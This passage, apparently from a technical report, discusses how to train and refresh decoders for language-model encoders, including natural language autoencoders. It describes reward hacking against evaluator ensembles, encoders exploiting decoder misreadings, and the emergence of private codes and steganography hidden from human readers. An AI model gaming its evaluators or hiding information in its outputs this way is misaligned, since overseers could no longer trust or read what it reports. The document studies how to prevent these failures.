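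This reward depends only on the evaluators' verdict, so it lacks the protection of a score based on the true state. Rentschler and Roberts got much better results by showing a single evaluator the correct answer in some of the prompts. Showing it in 10% of prompts kept accuracy stable, and showing it in 1% prevented most of the collapse.

### How much protection the differences provide

Counting the members of an ensemble overstates its value if their errors are correlated. If J decoders have errors of equal variance and an average correlation of ρ, the error of their mean is as large as that of

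J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent decoders. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use this effective size to study how optimization exploits an ensemble.

| Correlation between errors | 3 decoders | 5 decoders | 30 decoders | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 7.7 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 1.19 | 1.24 | 1.25 |

At a correlation of 0.5, going from five decoders to 30 raises the effective size from 1.67 to 1.94. Keeping five decoders and lowering the correlation to 0.4 raises it almost as much, to 1.92, and adding more decoders can then raise it further, toward 2.5.

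Afrin and Shihab also prove a limit on how much the mean can overestimate a message chosen as the best of K. If the errors have light tails, the expected overestimate, apart from any constant offset, is at most √(2 ln K) times a bound on the spread of the mean's error. For K = 1,000, the factor is 3.7. Using five decoders with a correlation of 0.5 reduces the spread by only 23% compared with one decoder, so a longer search can cancel the benefit.

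Developers can't detect the shared part of the decoders' error by measuring how much the decoders disagree. If a message were worth 0.2 less to human readers and every decoder overrated it by 0.2 more, all the scores would be the same, so nothing computed from them could distinguish the two cases. Developers need an outside measurement, such as human readings of a sample of messages.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) supports the case for averaging by proving that gains in a proxy reward carry over to the true reward when the two are close on the starting policy's outputs. Averaging more training runs brings the proxy closer only to the extent that their errors cancel, and any error the runs share remains.

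### Building an ensemble

For pretrained decoders, four or five is a sensible start. Coste and colleagues saw a clear improvement when they went from three reward models to four, but little from four to five. Small decoders trained from scratch take little compute and are more independent of each other, so ensembles of 10 to 30 can be worthwhile, as Wang and colleagues found.

With limited resources, a few varied decoders are better than many similar ones. Decoders that differ only in their fine-tuning seed vary the least, and separately pretrained models vary more. Models from different families, with different tokenizers and captions from different writers, should vary even more. If the task is narrow enough, it also helps to add a small decoder trained from scratch on good captions, because it hasn't learned the associations that the language models share.

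The best-of-n pilot described earlier can also check, before training, whether the decoders are varied enough. One decoder chooses the messages and the others score them. If their scores show nearly all of the gain but tests with people don't, the decoders share the misreading, and adding more of the same kind won't help. Steady agreement during training doesn't prove that training is safe, but rising disagreement is a reason to raise the disagreement penalty or stop.

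The mean of the decoders' log-probabilities is a reasonable first choice, since it already penalizes a message that even one decoder decodes very badly. The minimum is safer only if every decoder handles ordinary messages well. Either rule should still be used with a small KL penalty.

Each extra decoder takes up memory and adds a scoring pass for every message. Scoring a message usually takes less compute than writing it, and the decoders can run in parallel. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduces the overhead by giving one shared network several small output layers and taking the minimum of their outputs. This saves most of the memory, but the output layers all depend on the same representation of the text, so they are likely to share its errors. Drawing one decoder at random for each group of messages also saves computation. The expected reward is then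 the mean log-probability across decoders, but each update is noisier.

At least one decoder should be kept out of the ensemble for testing, even if this leaves only three or four for training. The test decoder should be the one least like the others. Eisenstein and colleagues found that an evaluator trained on the same preference data as the ensemble overrated the results, while a separate language model not trained on that data detected more exploitation. The final comparison with human readers is still necessary, even with a well-chosen test decoder.

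## Updating the decoder: periodic refresh and training at every step

KL penalties and ensembles make a frozen decoder harder to exploit, but they don't correct its errors. If the encoder finds a string that the decoder misreads, the decoder will keep misreading it until it is retrained. Retraining can remove the misreading or turn it into a private code, depending on the meaning the developer gives the string in the new training data.

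### The refresh procedure

In a refresh, the developer pauses the encoder's training, retrains the decoder and freezes it again:

1. Sample messages from the current encoder about states it has not trained on.
2. Label each message with the state that the decoder should infer from it.
3. Retrain the decoder on the new messages together with its original captions and the messages from earlier refreshes.
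4. Check that the decoder still reads ordinary captions well, then freeze it.
5. Resume the encoder's training, either from its current weights or from the reference policy.

The decoder score can rise or fall at a refresh even though the encoder hasn't changed, so scores from before and after are not comparable. Scoring one saved batch of messages with both the old and new decoders shows how much of the change comes from the decoder.

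### Human readings or true states

To label the messages, the developer can show people each message with the candidate states and record which state they choose. Alternatively, the developer can use the state the encoder was describing, which is already known and so requires no human labeling.

Suppose the encoder in the two-state example has switched to nonsense tokens. The table shows the probability the decoder assigns to the true state before and after a refresh, assuming the refreshed decoder fits its new data perfectly and people have read both kinds of message.

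| | Plain word | Nonsense token | Advantage of nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the refresh | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.095 nats |
| After a refresh on human readings | 0.95 | 0.50 | −0.642 nats |
| After a refresh on true states | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.105 nats |

Training the decoder on human readings of the encoder's messages removes the reward for nonsense, because people can only guess what it means and the decoder learns to guess too. Training it on the true states increases the reward slightly. The encoder sends each token for only one state, so the decoder learns to treat what was an accidental misreading as the token's meaning.

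For any set of messages, a decoder refitted on true states approaches the true posterior, p(S|M), given enough data. Its misreading term vanishes, and its score measures all the information in the messages, whether or not people can extract it. A decoder refitted on human readings approaches people's own probabilities, so its score estimates how well people would do.

True states can still be useful labels if the encoder already uses words as people do. In the game with "push red" and "push blue", *a* and *b* are the probabilities that the encoder and the decoder use the phrases in their English sense. With *b* frozen at 0.6, training raises *a* from 0.3 towards 1, but the reward cannot exceed 0.6. If the developer refits the decoder on true states when *a* has reached 0.8, "push red" goes with the red button 80% of the time, so *b* becomes 0.8. Further training and refreshes take both probabilities,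 and the reward, to 1. But if the developer refits when *a* is only 0.4, *b* becomes 0.4, and further training and refreshes take both probabilities to 0, which swaps the meanings of the phrases. Refitting on human readings instead would bring *b* close to 1 in either case.

Refreshing the decoder on true states therefore brings co-adaptation back with a delay. The encoder trains against a fixed decoder until the next refresh, when the decoder learns whatever conventions the encoder has developed. Before using true states, the developer needs to test the messages on people or a held-out decoder. Captions that people wrote don't need this test, because the encoder had no influence on them.

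People who read the encoder's messages for a refresh should be able to answer that they can't tell what a message means. The developer can record this answer as an even split between the candidates. Without this option, three people who guess between two states will all agree a quarter of the time, which makes a meaningless message look clear. Each refresh also needs new readers, because people who saw earlier messages may have learned the encoder's habits and would pass them on to the decoder.

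If three people read each of 1,000 messages at every refresh, three refreshes need 9,000 readings, less than half the number Shu and colleagues collected for their simulator. Replacing the readers with a language model would save money, but hints trained on Qwen's simulated decisions helped people much less than hints trained on real decisions.

### Four rounds of refreshing a reward model

No published experiment appears to have refreshed a decoder several times on human readings. The closest evidence comes from iterated reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers repeatedly collect preferences about a policy's latest answers and retrain the reward model on them. These labels, like human readings, come from outside the policy.

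Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, simulated four rounds of this process with instructions from AlpacaFarm, a benchmark for RLHF methods. In each round, the current policy, a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, generated two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and a gold reward model with seven billion parameters picked the better answer in place of people. Wolf and colleagues then trained a new proxy reward model with 70 million parameters on these comparisons and optimized a policy against it for 6,000 steps, with a very weak KL penalty. They ran most configurations with eight random seeds.

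In the first round, the gold score collapsed once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats from its starting point, and eventually became negative. By the fourth round, policies restarted from the original one kept a positive gold score even beyond that distance. The gap between proxy and gold scores shrank with each round, but most methods gained little after the third round, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth in every configuration.

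Wolf and colleagues compared several ways to carry information from one round to the next.

| Choice in each round | Best result | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons used to train the reward model | All comparisons from every round | The latest 1,000 comparisons, or a sample of the same size from all rounds, gave lower gold scores, especially between 50 and 200 nats |
| Reward for the policy | No clear winner among the small reward models | Averaging the scores or the weights of every round's reward model did about as well as using the latest one |
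| Starting point for the policy | The original policy | Continuing from the last policy kept the average gold score at or below zero in rounds three and four; starting partway between the last policy and its own starting point gave steady but incomplete improvement |

Using all the comparisons helps partly because there are more of them, and Gao and colleagues had already found that more data reduces overoptimization. But a reward model trained only on the latest 1,000 comparisons also prevented the collapse, even though it had no more data than the one in the first round. The fresh comparisons must therefore have helped because they covered answers closer to those the optimized policy writes.

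Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores, which can reveal disagreements that averages hide. In every round, the distributions diverged again once the policy had moved far enough. A refreshed reward model is therefore reliable mainly around the answers it was trained on, and the same should be true of a refreshed decoder.

Larger reward models changed one conclusion. By the fourth round, with 160 million parameters, averaging the scores from all rounds' reward models or taking the minimum score gave results close to those from pooling all the comparisons. A developer who refreshes a large decoder might therefore keep the old versions and use them as an ensemble, though their errors will probably be correlated.

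The results on restarting are the most relevant to training an encoder. When the policy continued from its previous weights, it overoptimized again in the second round and never recovered, even though its reward model kept improving. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to falling entropy, as the policy's answers became less and less varied. Moving the weights partway back to their initial values did not rescue the most badly overoptimized runs either.

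Low entropy prevents recovery because the encoder learns only from messages that it samples. If it writes nonsense 99.9% of the time and samples messages in groups of eight, only 0.8% of the groups will contain a plain word. In the rest, the refreshed decoder scores every message about equally poorly, so the comparison within the group provides almost no push towards plain language. An encoder restarted from the reference policy samples plain words from the first update. The restart discards some useful learning, but training against the refreshed decoder can usually recover it.

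### Replacing the decoder at intervals

Periodically restarting the decoder can also push the encoder to keep its messages regular, even without human labels, because a code that one decoder has learned over a long period may be hard for a new one to learn.

Li and Bowling (2019), in *Ease-of-Teaching and Language Structure from Emergent Communication*, tested this with 32 objects, one for each combination of eight colours and four shapes. The encoder described an object with two symbols from a set of eight, which initially had no meaning, and the decoder picked the object from five candidates. In one condition, the two trained together for 300,000 iterations. In the other, Li and Bowling replaced the decoder with an untrained one every 6,000 iterations, so the encoder trained with 50 decoders in turn. They repeated each condition 1,000 times.

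Both methods reached a success rate of about 97%, but replacing the decoder produced more regular languages. Li and Bowling measured regularity by topographic similarity, the correlation between how alike two objects are and how alike their messages are. A language with one symbol for each colour and one for each shape scores 1. The average score rose to 0.59 during training with replacements and fell to 0.51 with a single decoder. New decoders also learned the languages developed with replacements faster than those developed with a single decoder.

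When Li and Bowling trained the encoder with ten decoders, similarity stayed near 0.56 if they replaced the decoders one at a time and rose to 0.59 if they replaced all ten at once. With staggered replacement, nine of the ten decoders can still decode the current language, so a new one barely changes the encoder's average reward. The result suggests that a developer who restarts the members of an ensemble should restart them together.

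The higher similarity does not mean that people could read the messages. Every new decoder learned from the outcomes of the game, which depend on the true states, and the symbols had no human meaning to preserve. Like Rita and colleagues' finding that restarting the decoder improves generalization, the experiment supports the conclusion that resets favour a language that is easy to learn. To make the messages readable, each new decoder should start from a model trained on human language and learn to interpret the encoder's messages from human readings of them. Wolf and colleagues' reward models likewise started from the same base model in every round.

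### Renewing the encoder by imitation

Seeded iterated learning instead renews the encoder. It adapts an idea from research on the evolution of language, where a new generation learns from a limited sample of the previous one's speech. Regular patterns survive this transmission better than exceptions, because a learner can infer them from a few examples.

Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, started from an encoder and decoder that had trained on human language. Each round has three steps:

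1. Copy both models and train the copies together on the task for a limited number of updates.
2. Have the copied encoder write messages, and train the original encoder to imitate them.
3. Freeze the original encoder and train the original decoder to understand its new messages.

Lu and colleagues tested the method on a translation game. The encoder translated French captions into English, the decoder translated the English into German, and the reward depended only on the German. Because the captions had human English translations, they could measure how far the English had drifted. The table shows changes in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with a human translation. The starting scores were 15.7 for the German and 29.4 for the English.

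| Training | German | English |
|---|---|---|
| Only the decoder learns | +5.3 | No change |
| Encoder and decoder learn together | +11.3 | −10.2 |
| Seeded iterated learning | +12.6 | About the same as before |

Joint training improved the German more than twice as much as training the decoder alone, but it badly damaged the English, which came to contain invented words such as "cfighting". Seeded iterated learning improved the German slightly more than joint training did, without damaging the English. Limiting the length of the messages during joint training slowed the decline, but the English still lost 6.0 points.

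The imitation step seems to preserve the English. In most rounds, an independent language model assigned higher probability to the imitating encoder's messages than to those of the copy it had imitated. The protection lasts only while the rounds continue. When Lu and colleagues stopped them after 20,000, 40,000 or 60,000 updates and continued with joint training, the English score soon dropped sharply while the German score kept improving.

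The number of joint updates per round has to be moderate. In a simpler game with invented words, too few updates left the copy no time to improve at the task, and with too many, the copy had already drifted before the original encoder imitated it. Longer imitation eventually damaged the language if the original encoder matched the copy's full probability distribution over messages. This did not happen when it imitated only the copy's most probable messages, presumably because those messages contain fewer of the copy's quirks.

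These rounds never return to human text, and the encoder gradually gets worse at modelling it. A follow-up paper, *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020), compared the method with supervised self-play, which trains the encoder and decoder jointly but adds the ordinary loss on human translations at every step. Supervised self-play modelled human text better, but its English collapsed suddenly after about 150,000 updates. Giving the human data more weight delayed the collapse without preventing it, and also lowered the task score.

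When the collapse began, the task updates and the human-data updates started to point in opposite directions. Lu and colleagues suspect the cause was a mismatch between the human data, from a general translation collection, and the task, which used image captions. Keeping the imitation step and adding the human loss only while the copies trained avoided the collapse and gave the best English score of all the methods. Mixing human translations directly into the imitation data worked less well, and the results depended heavily on the proportion of human translations.

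None of these experiments tested the English on people, and the decoder still learned from correct German translations of whatever the encoder wrote. The experiments' main lesson for a refresh is that the human captions kept in the training data should describe the same kinds of states as the encoder's messages.

### Natural language autoencoders: an update at every step

Developers can also update the decoder at every training step, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic did with the natural language autoencoders they published in May 2026. Their decoder keeps learning from the true states, so nothing in the objective prevents the encoder and decoder from developing a private code.

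Both parts are modified copies of the language model under study. The encoder, called the activation verbalizer, receives a prompt for a description, with the activation vector inserted in place of one token. The decoder, called the activation reconstructor, contains only the layers up to the one that produced the activation. It processes the description, and a learned linear map turns its internal state at the last token into an estimate of the original vector.

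Each training step samples a batch of activations, and the encoder writes several descriptions of each. The encoder's reward for a description is the negative squared distance between the original activation and the decoder's estimate. On the same batch, the decoder takes one step of ordinary regression to predict the original activations from the descriptions. The performance measure is the share of variance explained, which is zero if the decoder always predicts the average activation and one if it reconstructs every activation perfectly.

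A KL penalty and a supervised start keep the descriptions readable. The penalty discourages the encoder from drifting from its initial style, and its coefficient was 0.01 in Bazzani and Mossing's runs. For the supervised start, Claude Opus 4.5 read passages of text and wrote what a language model might be processing at the end of each one. The encoder learned to produce these summaries from activations, and the decoder learned to produce activations from the summaries. The supervised start alone typically explained 30–40% of the variance, and reward training raised this to 60–80%. The variance explained grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of updates.

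The supervised start seems to be essential, because some early runs without it produced garbled text. Even with it, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expect that enough optimization would lead to steganography, where messages contain information hidden from human readers.

The decoder also kept something close to the ordinary meaning of words, at least for those tested in an experiment with edited descriptions. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyming couplet, the encoder's description of its activation mentioned a plan to end on "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to mention a mouse, ran both versions through the decoder and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activation. With a strong enough edit, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit" and most often chose "mouse" or "house", although the intervention worked only about half the time.

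In tests on three Claude models, training made the descriptions more informative, though some gains were small, such as a rise from 83% to 86% in classification accuracy for Opus 4.6. Writing quality declined steadily, and the share of false claims stayed roughly constant. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues that better reconstruction need not make the descriptions more truthful, because it shows that a text is sufficient to identify an activation, not that the text describes the activation correctly.

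The encoder can also raise its score by quoting the original text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sometimes saw it repeat sentences, which helps the decoder but gives a reader no new information about the model. Bazzani and Mossing measured the effect in a variant whose encoder received activations from 12 consecutive tokens. Its descriptions repeated 11.2 consecutive tokens of the text on average, compared with 2.8 for the standard version. A separate decoder given only the last 12 tokens of the text, with no description, explained 64% of the variance, while the full system explained about 80%. Much of a high score can therefore come from information already in the text, even if the encoder has no private code.

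Training at this frequency takes a lot of compute for large models. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, reward training took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors (576 processor-hours), not counting the initial supervised training. It raised the variance explained from 38% to 71%.

### What later experiments found

The experiment with deliberately false starting descriptions shows how much a decoder trained on true states can adapt. After the supervised start, the pair trained on false descriptions explained only 33% of the variance, compared with 61% for the ordinary pair. Reward training almost closed this gap, although nearly all of the claims from the pair trained on false descriptions remained implausible. The supervised start therefore gives the encoder a style and initial patterns of description, and later updates can make false patterns nearly as useful for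 reconstruction as truer ones. Dingeto likewise found private codes in pairs trained with the standard recipe, which does not reward secrecy.

Lek and colleagues checked whether the original text supported the claims in the descriptions. For four publicly released encoders from Anthropic, 76% to 93% of the claims were unsupported or contradicted. The descriptions were still informative, since a language model that read only the description could pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

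Unsupported claims rose during their own training runs, which seems to conflict with the roughly constant rate that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found. The two studies used different models, judges and definitions, so the results may not actually conflict. Neither study found that better reconstruction made the claims more accurate.

Lek and colleagues also measured how the decoder changes during joint training, using a variant of the method on Qwen2.5-7B. Over the first 200 updates, the decoder's score improved by 38.8 units on the encoder's new descriptions, but by only 5.7 on descriptions from before reward training. Most of what the decoder learned was therefore specific to the new descriptions. It may have been learning a private code, or the new descriptions may have contained more detail for it to use.

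A frozen copy of the decoder helps separate the encoder's progress from the decoder's. The copy gave the new descriptions a score of 0.466 and the old ones 0.332, so the encoder had improved even for a decoder that had not adapted to it. However, a frozen copy misses improvements that a decoder would have to learn to use. It is also a poor substitute for a held-out decoder, because the encoder trained against nearly identical weights at the start and may have learned some of their quirks.

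To make the reward steadier, Lek and colleagues scored descriptions with a running average of the decoder's weights. Each update sets the average to 99% of its previous value plus 1% of the current weights. If the weights changed suddenly and then stayed fixed, the average would move halfway to their new values in 69 updates. The encoder thus trains against a decoder that lags behind the current one, a compromise between freezing the decoder and updating it at every step. The averaged decoder still learns from true states, so averaging slows co-adaptation but doesn't prevent it. Lek and colleagues did not report a comparison without averaging, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

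### A decoder that can represent several possibilities

Lek and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the decoder having to return a single estimate. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. An explanation that correctly rules out up and down halves the possibilities. But left and right average to zero, just as all four directions do, so the decoder does no better with the explanation than without it, and the encoder gets no reward for that information.

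Flow-NLA instead gives the decoder the explanation and a noisy copy of the activation, and the decoder has to remove the noise. Ruling out up and down now helps, because the decoder can use this to exclude some of the nearby directions. In the example, the explanation scores about ln 2 = 0.69 nats, which is the information gained by halving the possibilities.

The table compares the two kinds of decoder. Classification accuracy is the share of questions about the text that a language model answered correctly from the description alone.

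| Model | Unsupported or contradicted claims: standard | Unsupported or contradicted claims: Flow-NLA | Classification accuracy: standard | Classification accuracy: Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 79.7% | 80.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 84.2% | 83.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 77.5% | 78.4% |

Flow-NLA reduced unsupported claims by 8 to 17 percentage points and produced fewer writing defects, with almost no change in classification accuracy. Predictions of whether the model would answer or refuse a request became slightly worse for two of the three models. Most claims remained unsupported, as expected, because the reward still compares the decoder's output only with the activation. A better decoder can reduce the pressure on the encoder to produce misleading text, but checking claims against the text requires labels from outside the encoder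 and decoder.

Bazzani and Mossing added such labels in the short factuality phase described earlier. Their judge compared the claims with the preceding text and with four continuations sampled from the model, and they weighted its verdict to account for about half of the variation in the reward. Vagueness rose only from 3.2 to 3.6 on the judge's scale, so a brief phase avoided most of the hedging that appeared when they used the judge throughout.

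### Choosing a schedule

The source of the labels affects the risks at least as much as the frequency of the updates.

| | Frozen | Refreshed on human readings | Refreshed on true states | Trained at every step on true states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevents | Co-adaptation | Co-adaptation, and continued exploitation of misreadings that people have labelled | Staleness, if refreshes are frequent enough | Staleness, and long exploitation of one fixed misreading |
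| Permits | Exploitation and staleness | Exploitation between refreshes, and misreadings of messages unlike any that people labelled | Exploitation between refreshes, which the next refresh can turn into a private code | A private code at any point in training |
| Costs | Training the decoder once | New readers and retraining in every round, and usually restarting the encoder | Retraining in every round, and a test of the messages beforehand | A decoder update at every step, and outside tests throughout |

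A frozen decoder is the simplest choice for a short run whose messages stay close to ordinary language. For a longer run, refreshing the decoder on human readings protects best, if the developer can afford to pay the readers. Training the decoder at every step makes sense mainly when no good decoder exists at the start, as with activations, for which people have never written captions.

The clearest sign that a refresh is due is a training score that keeps rising after the scores from human readers or a held-out decoder have stopped improving. The new data should consist of human readings, and the encoder should restart from the reference policy or from a checkpoint saved before the scores diverged. A refresh is also useful if people understand the encoder's messages better than the decoder does. The decoder is then limiting the encoder's progress, for example by giving a low score to a good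 word it never learned. In this case the encoder can continue from its current weights.

The decoder is stale if it has become worse at reading ordinary captions of current states. Retraining it on new human-written captions paired with the true states is enough to fix this, and realigning the states may take even less work. Training the decoder on the encoder's own messages is unnecessary for this repair and could teach it a private code.

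Scheduling refreshes by KL divergence is better than scheduling them by the number of updates, because the encoder can change at very different speeds in different runs. A sensible interval is the KL at which the held-out score levelled off in an earlier run with the same decoder. The developer can stop refreshing when a new round no longer improves human success. In Wolf and colleagues' simulation, this would usually have been after the third round.

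Whatever the schedule, the developer should reserve some human readings from each round only for testing, and should never refresh the held-out decoder.
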